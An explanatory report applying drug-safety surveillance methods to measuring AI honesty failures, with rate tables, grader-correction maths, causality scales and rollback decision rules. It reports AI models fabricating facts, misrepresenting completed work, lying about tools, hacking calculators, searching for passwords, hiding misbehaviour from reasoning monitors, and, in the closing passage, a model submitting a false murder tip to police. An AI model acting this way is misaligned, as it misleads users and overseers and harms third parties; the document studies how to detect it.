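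Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to increase soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers applied the second test to these posts and found that it would have raised an alert on October 29, 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew the update that made the same model flatter users. This suggests that a slow change can be visible in public complaints and anecdotes months before it becomes news.

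The test also depends heavily on the clusters. With the features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, the test never raised an alert, because the early "therapy" feature described later posts too poorly. The researchers also chose by hand which features to monitor, knowing which trend had turned out to matter. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, but the researchers doubt that anyone would have considered gratitude worth monitoring then.

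Using therapy posts as an example also avoids a difficulty specific to unsupported claims. Clustering groups reports by their text rather than by what went wrong. Complaints about invented court cases and misquoted court cases may form one cluster because they share legal vocabulary, while invented citations in law and medicine end up in different clusters. Someone who understands the failures has to read a sample from each cluster before making that cluster a category.

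The analyst must then begin the sequential test with reports that arrive after the category is created. Suppose that 30 complaints about false claims to have read an attachment form a new cluster, and 25 of them concern one version. The analyst formed the hypothesis from those 30 complaints, so testing it on them would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Starting afresh takes longer but preserves the guarantee. In their proposal for collecting individual reports, Dai and colleagues describe sequential testing of questions more complex than a single hypothesis as an open technical problem.

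Clustering can find only failures that people write about. With GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, for example, most users probably got the right sum and had no reason to complain, so no cluster would have formed.

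## Measuring failures by sampling real output

Active surveillance, which means checking a planned sample of real use, can find failures that nobody reports. In drug safety, researchers search health records for harms. These records also show how many people took the drug, so researchers can calculate how often a harm occurs.

Researchers at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, for example, could estimate how many seizures were linked to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. There was about one more seizure with fever for every 2,300 to 2,600 children who received it than if they had received the chickenpox vaccine separately.

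The FDA launched a similar programme for medicines, called Sentinel, in 2008. Insurers and health care organisations keep their own records in a common format, run a program the FDA sends them, and return the totals. The FDA used Sentinel's pilot to check the blood thinner dabigatran, which went on sale in the United States in 2010 and soon attracted many reports of serious bleeding. It found 1.6 stomach or bowel bleeds per 100,000 days of treatment with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin, the older alternative. There were probably so many reports because doctors were paying more attention to a new drug.

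But in 2014 a larger FDA study of older patients adjusted for differences between the two groups. It found more stomach and bowel bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, though less bleeding in the brain. Researchers who know the exposure can calculate a rate for each drug, but comparing the rates can mislead if the patients differ, just as comparing two chatbots can if their users differ.

### From random responses to an error rate

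A developer knows how many responses a model version has given and can often read them, so it can measure an error rate. It samples responses at random, splits each one into separate factual claims, has an automated grader check the claims against sources, and has people check some of the grader's decisions. The sample must be random because using conversations that users flagged would greatly overstate the rate. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within half a percentage point, the developer needs roughly 7,300 responses.

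The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one way to do the middle steps, which OpenAI used on public sets of test questions. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each response. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten by searching the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

For a more realistic measurement, OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a grader with web access look for errors. OpenAI published these results in August 2025:

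| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with at least one major false claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

OpenAI has since replaced all these models, but the table shows how much the measured improvement depends on what the developer counts. The share of claims with a minor or major error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, while the share of responses with at least one major error was 44% lower. The second measure also depends on the length of the answers, and gpt-5-main made fewer claims per response than GPT-4o.

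People who independently checked some of the claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be better than people at finding errors. The 75% is still hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI chose the claims. If it chose them at random and a tenth were false, a grader that approved every claim would have agreed with an accurate person 90% of the time.

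This kind of grader also checks only whether a claim is false, so it would pass a lucky guess. To measure unsupported claims, the grader would need the documents and search results available to the model, and a log of what the model did.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader misses some failures and flags some good responses. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good responses that it passes. If *p* is the true failure rate, the flagged rate is

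flagged rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the failures that the grader catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, if a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of responses, the true failure rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. In 1,000 responses there would be about 67 failures. The grader would correctly flag 53 of them and wrongly flag 47 other responses, for a total of 100 flags.

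The estimated true rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. At a specificity of 0.99, the same 10% would mean a true rate of 11.4%. At 0.90, it would mean a true rate of zero, with every flag a false alarm. Errors in the specificity matter even more for rare failures. If a grader wrongly flags 0.3% of good responses, it will flag about 300 of every 100,000 responses from a model that never fails.

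The developer also has to measure sensitivity and specificity on responses like the ones it wants to grade. OpenAI's 2025 work on deception shows why this is difficult. OpenAI ran a monitor on the models' written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. (This 4.8% is unrelated to gpt-5-thinking's 4.8% for major false claims.) OpenAI also tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, and estimated that it caught 84% of the deceptive ones and that 81% of its flags were correct.

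The monitor's sensitivity was 84%. Its precision was 81%, but precision depends on how much deception the test set contains. If half of the conversations in the set were deceptive, the monitor must have flagged about 20% of the honest ones. It can't have flagged honest responses at that rate in the representative conversations, where it flagged only 2.1% of all gpt-5-thinking's responses. So either the test set contained little deception or the monitor behaved differently on it. Because OpenAI did not publish the proportion of deceptive conversations in the test set, outsiders can't correct the 2.1% for the monitor's errors.

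A developer can avoid this problem by having people check two random selections from the real sample, one of responses the grader flagged and one of responses it passed. In the earlier example, they would find that about 53% of the flagged responses and 1.5% of the passed responses were real failures. The true rate is then 0.10 × 0.533 + 0.90 × 0.0148, which again gives 6.7%. If failures are rare, people have to read many responses. If they checked 300 passed responses and found no failures, up to 1% of the passed responses could still be failures, which might be several times the rate the developer was trying to measure.

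### The latest rates from real conversations

The most recent published rates of honesty failures in real conversations appear to be those for GPT-5.4. To check their forecasts, Williams and colleagues graded responses that ChatGPT users received between one and three weeks after the model's release in March 2026. The table gives the number of cases per 100,000 responses, with the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2:

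| Type of failure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

At 100 million responses a day, GPT-5.4 would misrepresent its work about 259,000 times a day. False statements about tools increased the most, more than tripling. In a sample of about 700,000 responses, that increase is far too large to be chance, although a change in the users' tasks or the model's standing instructions could have contributed.

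GPT-5.4's 0.32% for fabricated facts is not directly comparable with gpt-5-thinking's 4.8% for major false claims, so the two figures do not show that ChatGPT became 15 times as accurate. The grader for the 4.8% figure checked claims on the web. The grader for the 0.32% figure read the model's reasoning and looked for fabrication, so it would probably miss an honest mistake.

For newer models, OpenAI has published comparisons from difficult or simulated tasks. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work. Its monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's attempts and 19.46% of Sol's for low-severity misbehaviour, which includes overclaiming success but also other behaviour, such as searching for passwords. These percentages are far higher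 than the rates in ordinary chats, but they don't show that Astra is less honest than GPT-5.4, because a coding task can involve hundreds of steps and any of them might be flagged.

### How the grader's instructions change the rate

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much an error rate depends on the grader in *One note in three*. They put 142 recorded, simulated or scripted medical consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes in 12 passes, flagged 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of those 5,898 against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements.

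The reviewers upheld 618 errors in 177 of the notes (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Some notes of telephone consultations described physical examinations that couldn't have taken place. One patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Another note recorded a heart test as done when the clinic hadn't yet arranged it. Of the 618 errors, 388 were invented or incorrect statements, and 143 were omissions, which are not unsupported claims.

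The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, again under a more lenient instruction. It was to keep any error, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the patient's record. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
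|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did.

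The error rate depends on what counts as an error, so neither 28% nor 97% is the true rate. Doctors' judgements suggest that the strict rate is too low. A physician on the team, who didn't know what the reviewers had decided, agreed with 20 of 21 errors the reviewers had upheld, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. The two also accepted all 13 errors they saw that the reviewers had rated important and then rejected. However, Fox and colleagues point out that people asked to check flagged errors may tend to accept them.

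Two developers whose models make errors equally often could therefore publish very different error rates. Even a ranking made with a single grader may not be reliable. Under the strict instruction, the share of possible errors upheld was four and a half times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient one it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes changed places. A fair comparison would give each product the same tasks, use the same grader and instruction throughout, and repeat the grading under a second instruction to see whether the ranking changes. Fox and colleagues published their prompts and software so that others could do this. NHS England already tells health organisations to ask suppliers of AI scribes for their error rates, but there is no standard method for measuring them.

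Comparing rates over time is difficult for the same reason, since developers keep improving their graders. Suppose an old grader found errors in 5% of one version's responses, and a new, stricter grader finds them in 8% of the next version's. If the new grader also finds errors in 10% of the old responses, the model has improved even though the measured rate rose. Regrading old responses takes little effort if the developer's privacy rules let it keep them.

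A new model can also make an unchanged grader less sensitive. If the true failure rate stays at 5% but the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the grader will catch failures in 2% of responses instead of 4%, and failures will seem to have halved. This is a risk for graders that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, so the developer needs to measure the grader's sensitivity again for each new model.

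### Using samples and reports together

A random sample measures common failures well but is poor at finding rare ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its replay method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. At 100 million responses a day, a failure at that rate would still happen 500 times a day, or 15,000 times a month. If users reported 1% of the cases, the developer would receive 150 reports a month, which should be enough for someone to notice the problem.

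Reports can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. The developer can then write a grader for the new failure and run it on stored samples from several versions to find out how common it is and when it began. Sampling works better than reports for failures that users have no reason to notice, such as calculator hacking.

Samples can also help interpret user reports. Suppose an estimate from samples is that one version invented 20,000 citations in a month and another invented 10,000, and that users sent 200 reports about each. By that estimate, users reported 1% of the first version's failures and 2% of the second's. The sequential test of a version's share of reports requires an assumption about how readily each version's users report failures, which a sample can replace with an estimate.

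OpenAI has tried a method between the two. It uses AI judges to find places in past conversations where the user's mood got worse, and to assess whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour, so the search is more efficient, and no one has to press a button. The method can't give a failure rate, because the sample isn't random, and it would tend to miss flattery and other falsehoods that please the user.

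### Estimating what both methods missed

If two methods search the same responses, researchers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists developed this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

For example, suppose a hospital's AI scribe writes 2,000 notes in a month. An automated grader checks all of them and finds 60 false statements. Doctors report 40, of which 12 are also on the grader's list. The doctors therefore reported 12 of the grader's 60, or 20%. If they also reported 20% of all the false statements, their 40 reports imply a total of 200. In general,

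*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists, *m* is the number of failures on both, and *N* is the estimated total. Here the two lists contain 88 different false statements, so both methods missed about 112.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. That is seldom true, because an obvious failure is easy for both the grader and the doctors to find. Suppose the notes actually contain 500 false statements, 100 obvious and 400 subtle:

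| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by the grader | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Reported by doctors | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| On both lists | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 400 | 176 |

Within each group, obvious and subtle, the grader and the doctors find failures independently, so the formula gives the correct total for each. Applied to all failures together, it gives 176 instead of 500. The hospital would think it had missed 37 false statements when it had missed 361.

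Separating obvious failures from subtle ones would fix this example in theory, but the estimate for subtle failures would be unreliable because it depends on a single match. With two matches, the estimate would have been 200 instead of 400, and with none, the formula would have divided by zero.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. False alarms lengthen the grader's list without adding matches. A match is missed if nobody realises that a doctor's complaint and a grader's flag are about the same sentence. If the doctors mostly report the kinds of error that the grader can't detect, there will be few matches and the estimate will be far too high.

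The method suits a hospital or law firm that can check every document. It is impractical for a large chatbot, because a random sample of one response in 1,000 would contain very few of the failures that users reported. A developer could instead run the grader on all responses to one type of request, such as requests for legal references, and compare the results with users' reports about those requests. If that system's errors are mainly a mix of obvious and subtle ones, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

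### Private conversations and other blind spots

Many people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages and don't want those conversations analysed. The rates for GPT-5.4 exclude the same conversations as the replay study, such as those from business accounts and users who opted out, as well as ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the conversations that remain. If half of a model's use were excluded, and false accounts of completed work were twice as common in that half, the overall rate would be 389 per 100,000 instead of 259.

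Outside researchers face a greater obstacle because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually can't share private conversations with them. Following Sentinel's model, an outside body could write the grader and the sampling rules, and the developer could run them on its own computers and return only the counts. The outside body would still need to confirm that the developer had drawn the sample properly, perhaps by reading a few hundred transcripts on the developer's premises.

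Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer never sees the output. Even when a company uses a model through the developer's servers, the developer may lack the information to check an answer. A hospital is better placed to check its own AI scribe because it can record the visit.

The AI models that searched and reviewed the 565 scribe notes cost only about $530 to run. But a hospital that did the same with real patients would send full transcripts to two AI companies and need legal agreements with both. It could replace patients' names first, as long as it used the same substitute name in the transcript and the note. If it blanked the names out, the grader couldn't detect invented ones. The hospital would also need a fairly large sample. Fox and colleagues got an interval of 20.5% to 36.6% from 115 notes, which is too wide to distinguish two products whose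 error rates differ by ten percentage points.

Graders can't check some claims, such as those about what a user's late grandmother liked to cook or about work that the system didn't record. Developers should count these claims separately. If a grader marks 50 of 1,000 claims false and 100 unsure, the error rate is between 5% and 15%, and publishing only the 5% would treat every unsure claim as true.

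Graders also have more trouble noticing omissions than errors. In a companion study by Fox and colleagues, AI judges that compared notes with transcripts were fairly good at detecting added or altered statements, but did little better than chance at detecting omissions. An omission can be an honesty failure when it misleads, as when a coding assistant reports the tests that passed but not the ones that failed.

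Developers that measure their own models choose the sample, the grader and the instruction, and decide whether to publish the result. Fox and colleagues describe a scribe company that reported its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information. A reader couldn't tell from the percentage that the company counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

Publishing the method in advance makes it harder to choose one that gives flattering results, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. When Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, they entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error made their forecasting method look better than it was. It would also have made the fabrication rate appear to more than quadruple between the two models, when it rose by about a fifth. They found the mistake themselves, then corrected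 and disclosed it, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked either figure against the conversations.

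## Judging the cause and deciding when to act

A cluster of reports or a rise in a measured error rate may mean that something is wrong with a model version, but it doesn't establish the cause. Drug reviewers have the same difficulty, because sick people develop new symptoms whether or not they take a new drug. Many use one of two standard scales to judge whether the drug caused a symptom.

One is the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages its database of reports. It has six categories:

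| Category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, it eased when the patient stopped the drug, and it returned if the patient took the drug again |
| Probable | The timing fits, another cause is unlikely, and the event eased when the patient stopped the drug |
| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event |
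| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | Reviewers need more information and are looking for it |
| Unassessable | The information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can get more |

Medsafe, New Zealand's regulator, defines "certain" similarly. Its *Adverse Reaction Reporting* requires the event to return on rechallenge only if giving the medicine again was appropriate, since a second dose could kill someone who had a severe reaction to the first.

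The WHO-UMC system leaves reviewers to weigh the evidence themselves. The other scale, Naranjo's, gives points for the answers to ten questions. These six matter most in practice:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it ease when the patient stopped the drug? | +1 | 0 |
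| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence that the event happened? | +1 | 0 |

The other four questions are about placebos, drug levels in the blood, changes of dose and the patient's earlier reactions. An answer of "don't know" scores zero. A total of 9 or more counts as a definite causal link between the drug and the event, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful.

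Suppose a patient develops a rash two days after starting an antibiotic that is known to cause rashes. A doctor sees the rash, finds no other explanation, and watches it fade after the patient stops the drug. This case scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 7, or "probable". If the rash came back when the patient took the antibiotic again, the score would rise to 9, or "definite".

Reports seldom contain enough information for a high score. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge in only 0.4% of the reports in the FDA's 2024 data. Lopez and colleagues gave experts 1,562 pairs of drug and event, and every pair scored zero on five of the ten Naranjo questions. None reached "definite", and only ten reached "probable".

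### How often assessors disagree

The Naranjo scale was a response to disagreement among experts. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 suspected reactions without a scale. Pairs of assessors chose the same category in 38% to 63% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was between 0.21 and 0.40. When the same people used the new scale, they agreed in 83% to 92% of cases.

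Other researchers have not matched that result. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (2011), Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues had seven assessors apply the Naranjo scale to two sets of 40 cases from a children's hospital, and got kappas of 0.45 and 0.44. The scale also gave low scores to some obvious cases. The assessors all thought chemotherapy had caused one child's repeated fevers and low white cell counts, but the score fell short of "definite" because so many answers were "don't know".

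Gallagher and colleagues designed a flowchart to replace the scale, and their kappa on the second set of cases rose to 0.60. But when Mouton, Mehta and colleagues tried the flowchart in South Africa, their kappa was only 0.27 (*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, 2017). The looser WHO-UMC system did better, with a kappa of 0.61 and exact agreement in 34 of 48 cases. The inventors of a scale probably agree with each other partly because they settled its ambiguities while designing it.

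Mouton and colleagues also found that three of their four assessors tended to favour one category, whichever method they used. One preferred "probable", another "possible" and the third "unlikely". If a reporting system for AI models gave each report to a single reviewer, its ratings would therefore reflect that reviewer's habits as well as the facts of the case. Assigning two reviewers to each report would at least show where their judgements differ.

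Regulators rarely have to decide from a single case. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, a signal typically needs more than one report, and the centre judges a series of cases by the Bradford Hill criteria. These include how strong the association is, whether it appears consistently in different places, and whether the effect increases with dose. A hundred reports that are each only "possible" can together make a convincing case, unless they all share the same alternative explanation.

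### One wrong answer about travel insurance

Whether an AI model is at fault depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the claim was unsupported. The second is whether the model produced the claim or it came from the user's documents, the search results or the instructions of the company that built the product. The third is whether this version makes such claims more often than the last one did. A reviewer who confuses these questions may retrain a model when the error was in a document.

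In an invented case, a travel insurer runs a chatbot on another company's model, and a customer asks whether her policy covers flights cancelled by a strike. The chatbot answers, "Yes, under section 4.2." She books a flight, a strike cancels it, and the insurer refuses her claim. She complains and attaches the conversation.

To find out whether the claim was unsupported, a reviewer reads the text the model was given. In this case, the log contains the right policy, and section 4.2 excludes strikes, so the claim was unsupported. If the insurer had uploaded the wrong policy, one that covered strikes, the answer would have been false but supported, and the insurer would need to replace the document.

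The reviewer then looks for the source of the error. The log also shows that the search tool fetched an outdated web page, and that the insurer had told the chatbot to answer every question about cover with a clear yes or no. The reviewer re-runs the conversation 200 times as it was, and then 200 times after each of three changes:

| What the reviewer changed | Wrong answers in 200 runs |
|---|---|
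| Nothing | 24 |
| Removed the outdated web page | 23 |
| Removed the yes-or-no instruction | 6 |
| Used the previous model version | 14 |

The web page made almost no difference. The insurer's instruction made the error about four times as common, but the model still made it in 3% of runs without the instruction. So both companies have something to fix. The insurer can delete the instruction that afternoon, but the developer will need longer to make the model guess less often.

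These runs don't show whether the new version is worse, because the difference between 24 and 14 could be chance and one question about strikes may not be typical. The reviewer therefore asks both versions 2,000 stored questions about insurance cover. The new version gives unsupported answers to 60 and the old one to 36. The increase is 1.2 percentage points (95% interval about 0.3 to 2.1), so the new version is probably worse, though by less than the original complaint might suggest.

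Balendran and colleagues propose much the same procedure for hospital AI. Instead of checking whether another drug could explain a reaction, they propose removing one component at a time.

Parts of the procedure are already in use. At Canvas Medical, which makes the AI scribe Hyperscribe, engineers can use logs of each stage to trace a wrong entry in a patient's chart to the stage where it arose, according to Shah and colleagues. The company also ran seven versions of its product on the same 823 cases. The median quality score stayed at about 84% through four versions, three of which changed the instructions and data formats, then rose to about 95% when the company switched to newer underlying models. Without that comparison, the engineers might have credited the improvement to their own changes.

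In some investigations, Canvas concluded that the product was working as designed and the clinician had expected something else. In others, it didn't find a cause. The company's example of a problem that needed longer research is one patient's data appearing in another's record.

### Re-running as rechallenge

Re-running a conversation hundreds of times costs a few dollars and usually harms no one, so rechallenge, which is rarely available for drugs, could become the standard first step for AI models.

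The danger is to conclude too much from a failure that doesn't return. If a model makes a certain false claim in 1% of runs, the probability that it won't appear in 50 runs is

0.99^50 = 0.605

or about 61%. A reviewer who tried 50 times and closed the case as "could not reproduce" would be wrong more often than not. By the rule of three, the reviewer needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, or about 3,000 if it occurs once in 1,000 runs.

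Many reports will describe rare failures. If a million people ask similar questions and one answer in 10,000 is badly wrong, 100 people get a wrong answer, and those are the people who complain. If the developer's log matches the customer's transcript, the reviewer has proof that the failure happened. Re-running the prompt shows how often it happens, which helps set priorities but doesn't test the customer's honesty.

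If a failure returns when the reviewer re-runs the whole conversation, this shows only that the complete setup produces it. A faulty document in the conversation, for example, will cause the error again. Only removing components one at a time will show which one is responsible.

The reviewer also cannot make the result certain by setting the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero. Ha and colleagues did this and gave each case to several models five times. The answers still varied, with a kappa between runs of 0.73 to 0.92.

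Re-running is also harmless only if the model can only write text. An agent that sends an email or submits a form will do it again, so the reviewer has to give it simulated tools or a copy of the website.

### Withdrawing a version, and what silent updates destroy

Drug reviewers also learn from dechallenge, stopping the drug to see whether the symptom fades. For a model, a reviewer can do this by running the same input on another version, as in the insurance example, or the developer can withdraw the suspect version from real use and see whether the failures stop.

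Withdrawing the new version is the more realistic test, because it includes users and tasks that nobody thought to save examples from, but the result is easier to misread. After OpenAI withdrew its ChatGPT update in April 2025, reports of flattery would have fallen even if the older model had flattered people just as much, because news coverage had died down. A developer can avoid this problem by returning a random half of users to the old version and comparing sampled answers from the two halves over the same week.

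Unannounced updates make both methods less reliable. Suppose a user reports a failure on Monday, the developer edits the model's standing instructions on Tuesday, and an outside reviewer re-runs the conversation 300 times on Wednesday without reproducing the failure. The reviewer can't tell whether the edit fixed the problem or the failure is too rare to show up. If the developer reverses the edit a month later, the failure may return without anyone knowing why.

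Drug manufacturers have to keep samples from each batch so that investigators can test what patients took. In the United States, they must generally keep them until a year after the batch's expiry date. A model developer would likewise keep each version in working order, along with its instructions and a dated list of changes, long enough to investigate late reports. Storing an old version costs little, but running it needs expensive hardware, so a developer might reasonably offer it only to investigators. The developer would also have to save a copy of any web page the model read.

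### A rule for acting before the investigation ends

Investigating takes time, and if the fault is real, people go on being harmed until it ends. If the fault is not real, acting early does harm for nothing. A simple rule balances the two. Act early when the probability that the signal is real, times the harm per day, times the number of days the investigation would take, exceeds the expected cost of acting wrongly. In symbols:

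*p* × *h* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *K*

Here *p* is the probability that the signal is real, *h* is the harm per day that acting would prevent, *d* is the length of the investigation in days, and *K* is the harm the action would cause if the signal is false.

On the day the first complaints arrive, before anyone has re-run anything, the insurer's staff think there is a 30% chance that the new model version has made the chatbot substantially worse. If it has, wrong answers cost customers and the company $10,000 a day, and an investigation would take 14 days. The insurer could add a warning to every answer, which might prevent a fifth of the harm. It could return to the old version during the investigation, which would cost $12,000 for switching twice and $2,000 a day for losing the new version's improvements. Or it could give up the new version for good and lose $2 million in expected savings.

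| Step | Harm prevented in 14 days if the signal is real | Cost if it is false | Worth taking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | $28,000 | $2,000 | 7% |
| Temporary rollback | $140,000 | $40,000 | 22% |
| Permanent withdrawal | $140,000 | $2,000,000 | 93% |

At 30%, the rollback is worthwhile because 0.3 × $140,000 is $42,000, which is more than 0.7 × $40,000, or $28,000. At 20%, the warning is still worthwhile but the rollback is not.

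The last column shows why a reversible step needs less proof. A rollback protects customers during the investigation as well as a permanent withdrawal does, and if the alarm was false, its drawbacks end after two weeks. The company can therefore roll back on weak evidence and use the time to gather the strong evidence that a permanent withdrawal requires. Restrictions fall in between. The insurer could, for example, block only the chatbot's answers to questions about strikes.

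A faster investigation can make waiting the better choice. If re-running could settle the matter in one day, waiting would do at most $10,000 of harm, and a one-day rollback would cost $14,000. The insurer should then act early only if *p* were above 58%.

The probability *p* is hard to estimate, and it can't be read from the alarm threshold of a statistical test. Suppose that one version in 20 has a serious fault, and that a test detects 80% of these faults and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound versions. Among 100 versions, the test would raise on average 4 true alarms and 4.75 false ones, so only 46% of alarms would be right. For the insurer, that probability is more than high enough to justify a rollback but far too low to justify a permanent withdrawal.

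Harm is also hard to quantify when it consists of false beliefs. The older version has faults too, so *h* should be the harm that remains after subtracting what the older version would cause. Balendran and colleagues warn that hospitals may disable a faulty AI system without trying to correct it, which disrupts the work that depends on it. Frequent false alarms also teach users to ignore warnings, an effect that a single calculation leaves out.

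### Rofecoxib and the Janssen vaccine

Merck took more than four years to act on early evidence against the painkiller rofecoxib. In 2000, a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis found heart attacks in 0.4% of those taking rofecoxib and 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected people's hearts, which was possible. The same trial also showed that rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems, which was the reason for taking it. The FDA added the heart findings to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo ruled out naproxen as the explanation.

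David Graham, a drug safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, an average of at least 45 a day over its roughly five years on sale. If someone had given the worrying explanation only a 30% chance when the trial was published in November 2000, the expected harm from waiting until the withdrawal, about 1,400 days later, would have been 0.3 × 45 × 1,400, or roughly 19,000 cases.

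This calculation relies on hindsight, because nobody in 2000 knew the figure of 45 a day. But doctors already knew that millions of people were taking the drug and that heart attacks were common in patients their age, so even a modest increase in risk would cause a lot of harm. The rule would have supported a prominent warning, and a restriction for patients with heart disease, long before it supported a withdrawal.

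Officials acted within weeks on very few reports about the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine. On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause after six women aged 18 to 48 developed blood clots in the veins of the brain along with low platelet levels. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, which meant less than one reported case per million doses.

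Six reports were enough to make *p* high because that combination is extremely rare without a cause and European regulators had just linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which has a similar design. The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. When the pause ended after ten days, officials had found 15 cases among about 8 million doses, and they allowed vaccinations to resume with a warning. In 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take a different one.

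The pause remains debatable. At 15 cases in 8 million doses, withholding two million doses would have prevented about four cases, while some people went without protection from COVID-19 and public confidence in the vaccine fell. The argument for pausing is that officials didn't yet know how many cases there would be. Doctors had not been looking for the condition, so the six reports could have been a small fraction of the real total. Two other vaccines were also available, so a false alarm would do less harm.

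Long delays are more typical than ten-day pauses. In 2016 Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson reviewed 462 medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. The median time from the first report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the delays ranged from one to 15 years. The delays did not consistently shorten over the decades. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

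The review doesn't show that regulators should have acted six years sooner, since a first report is often weak evidence. It also covers only withdrawn drugs, which leaves out early reports about drugs that stayed on the market. But a six-year delay would make monitoring useless for AI models, because developers replace most versions within months.

### A false murder tip

On July 18, 2026, during a test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site, which *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) identifies as PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. The model filled in the site's form and claimed to have seen someone near the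 scene: "I recall seeing someone matching the description."

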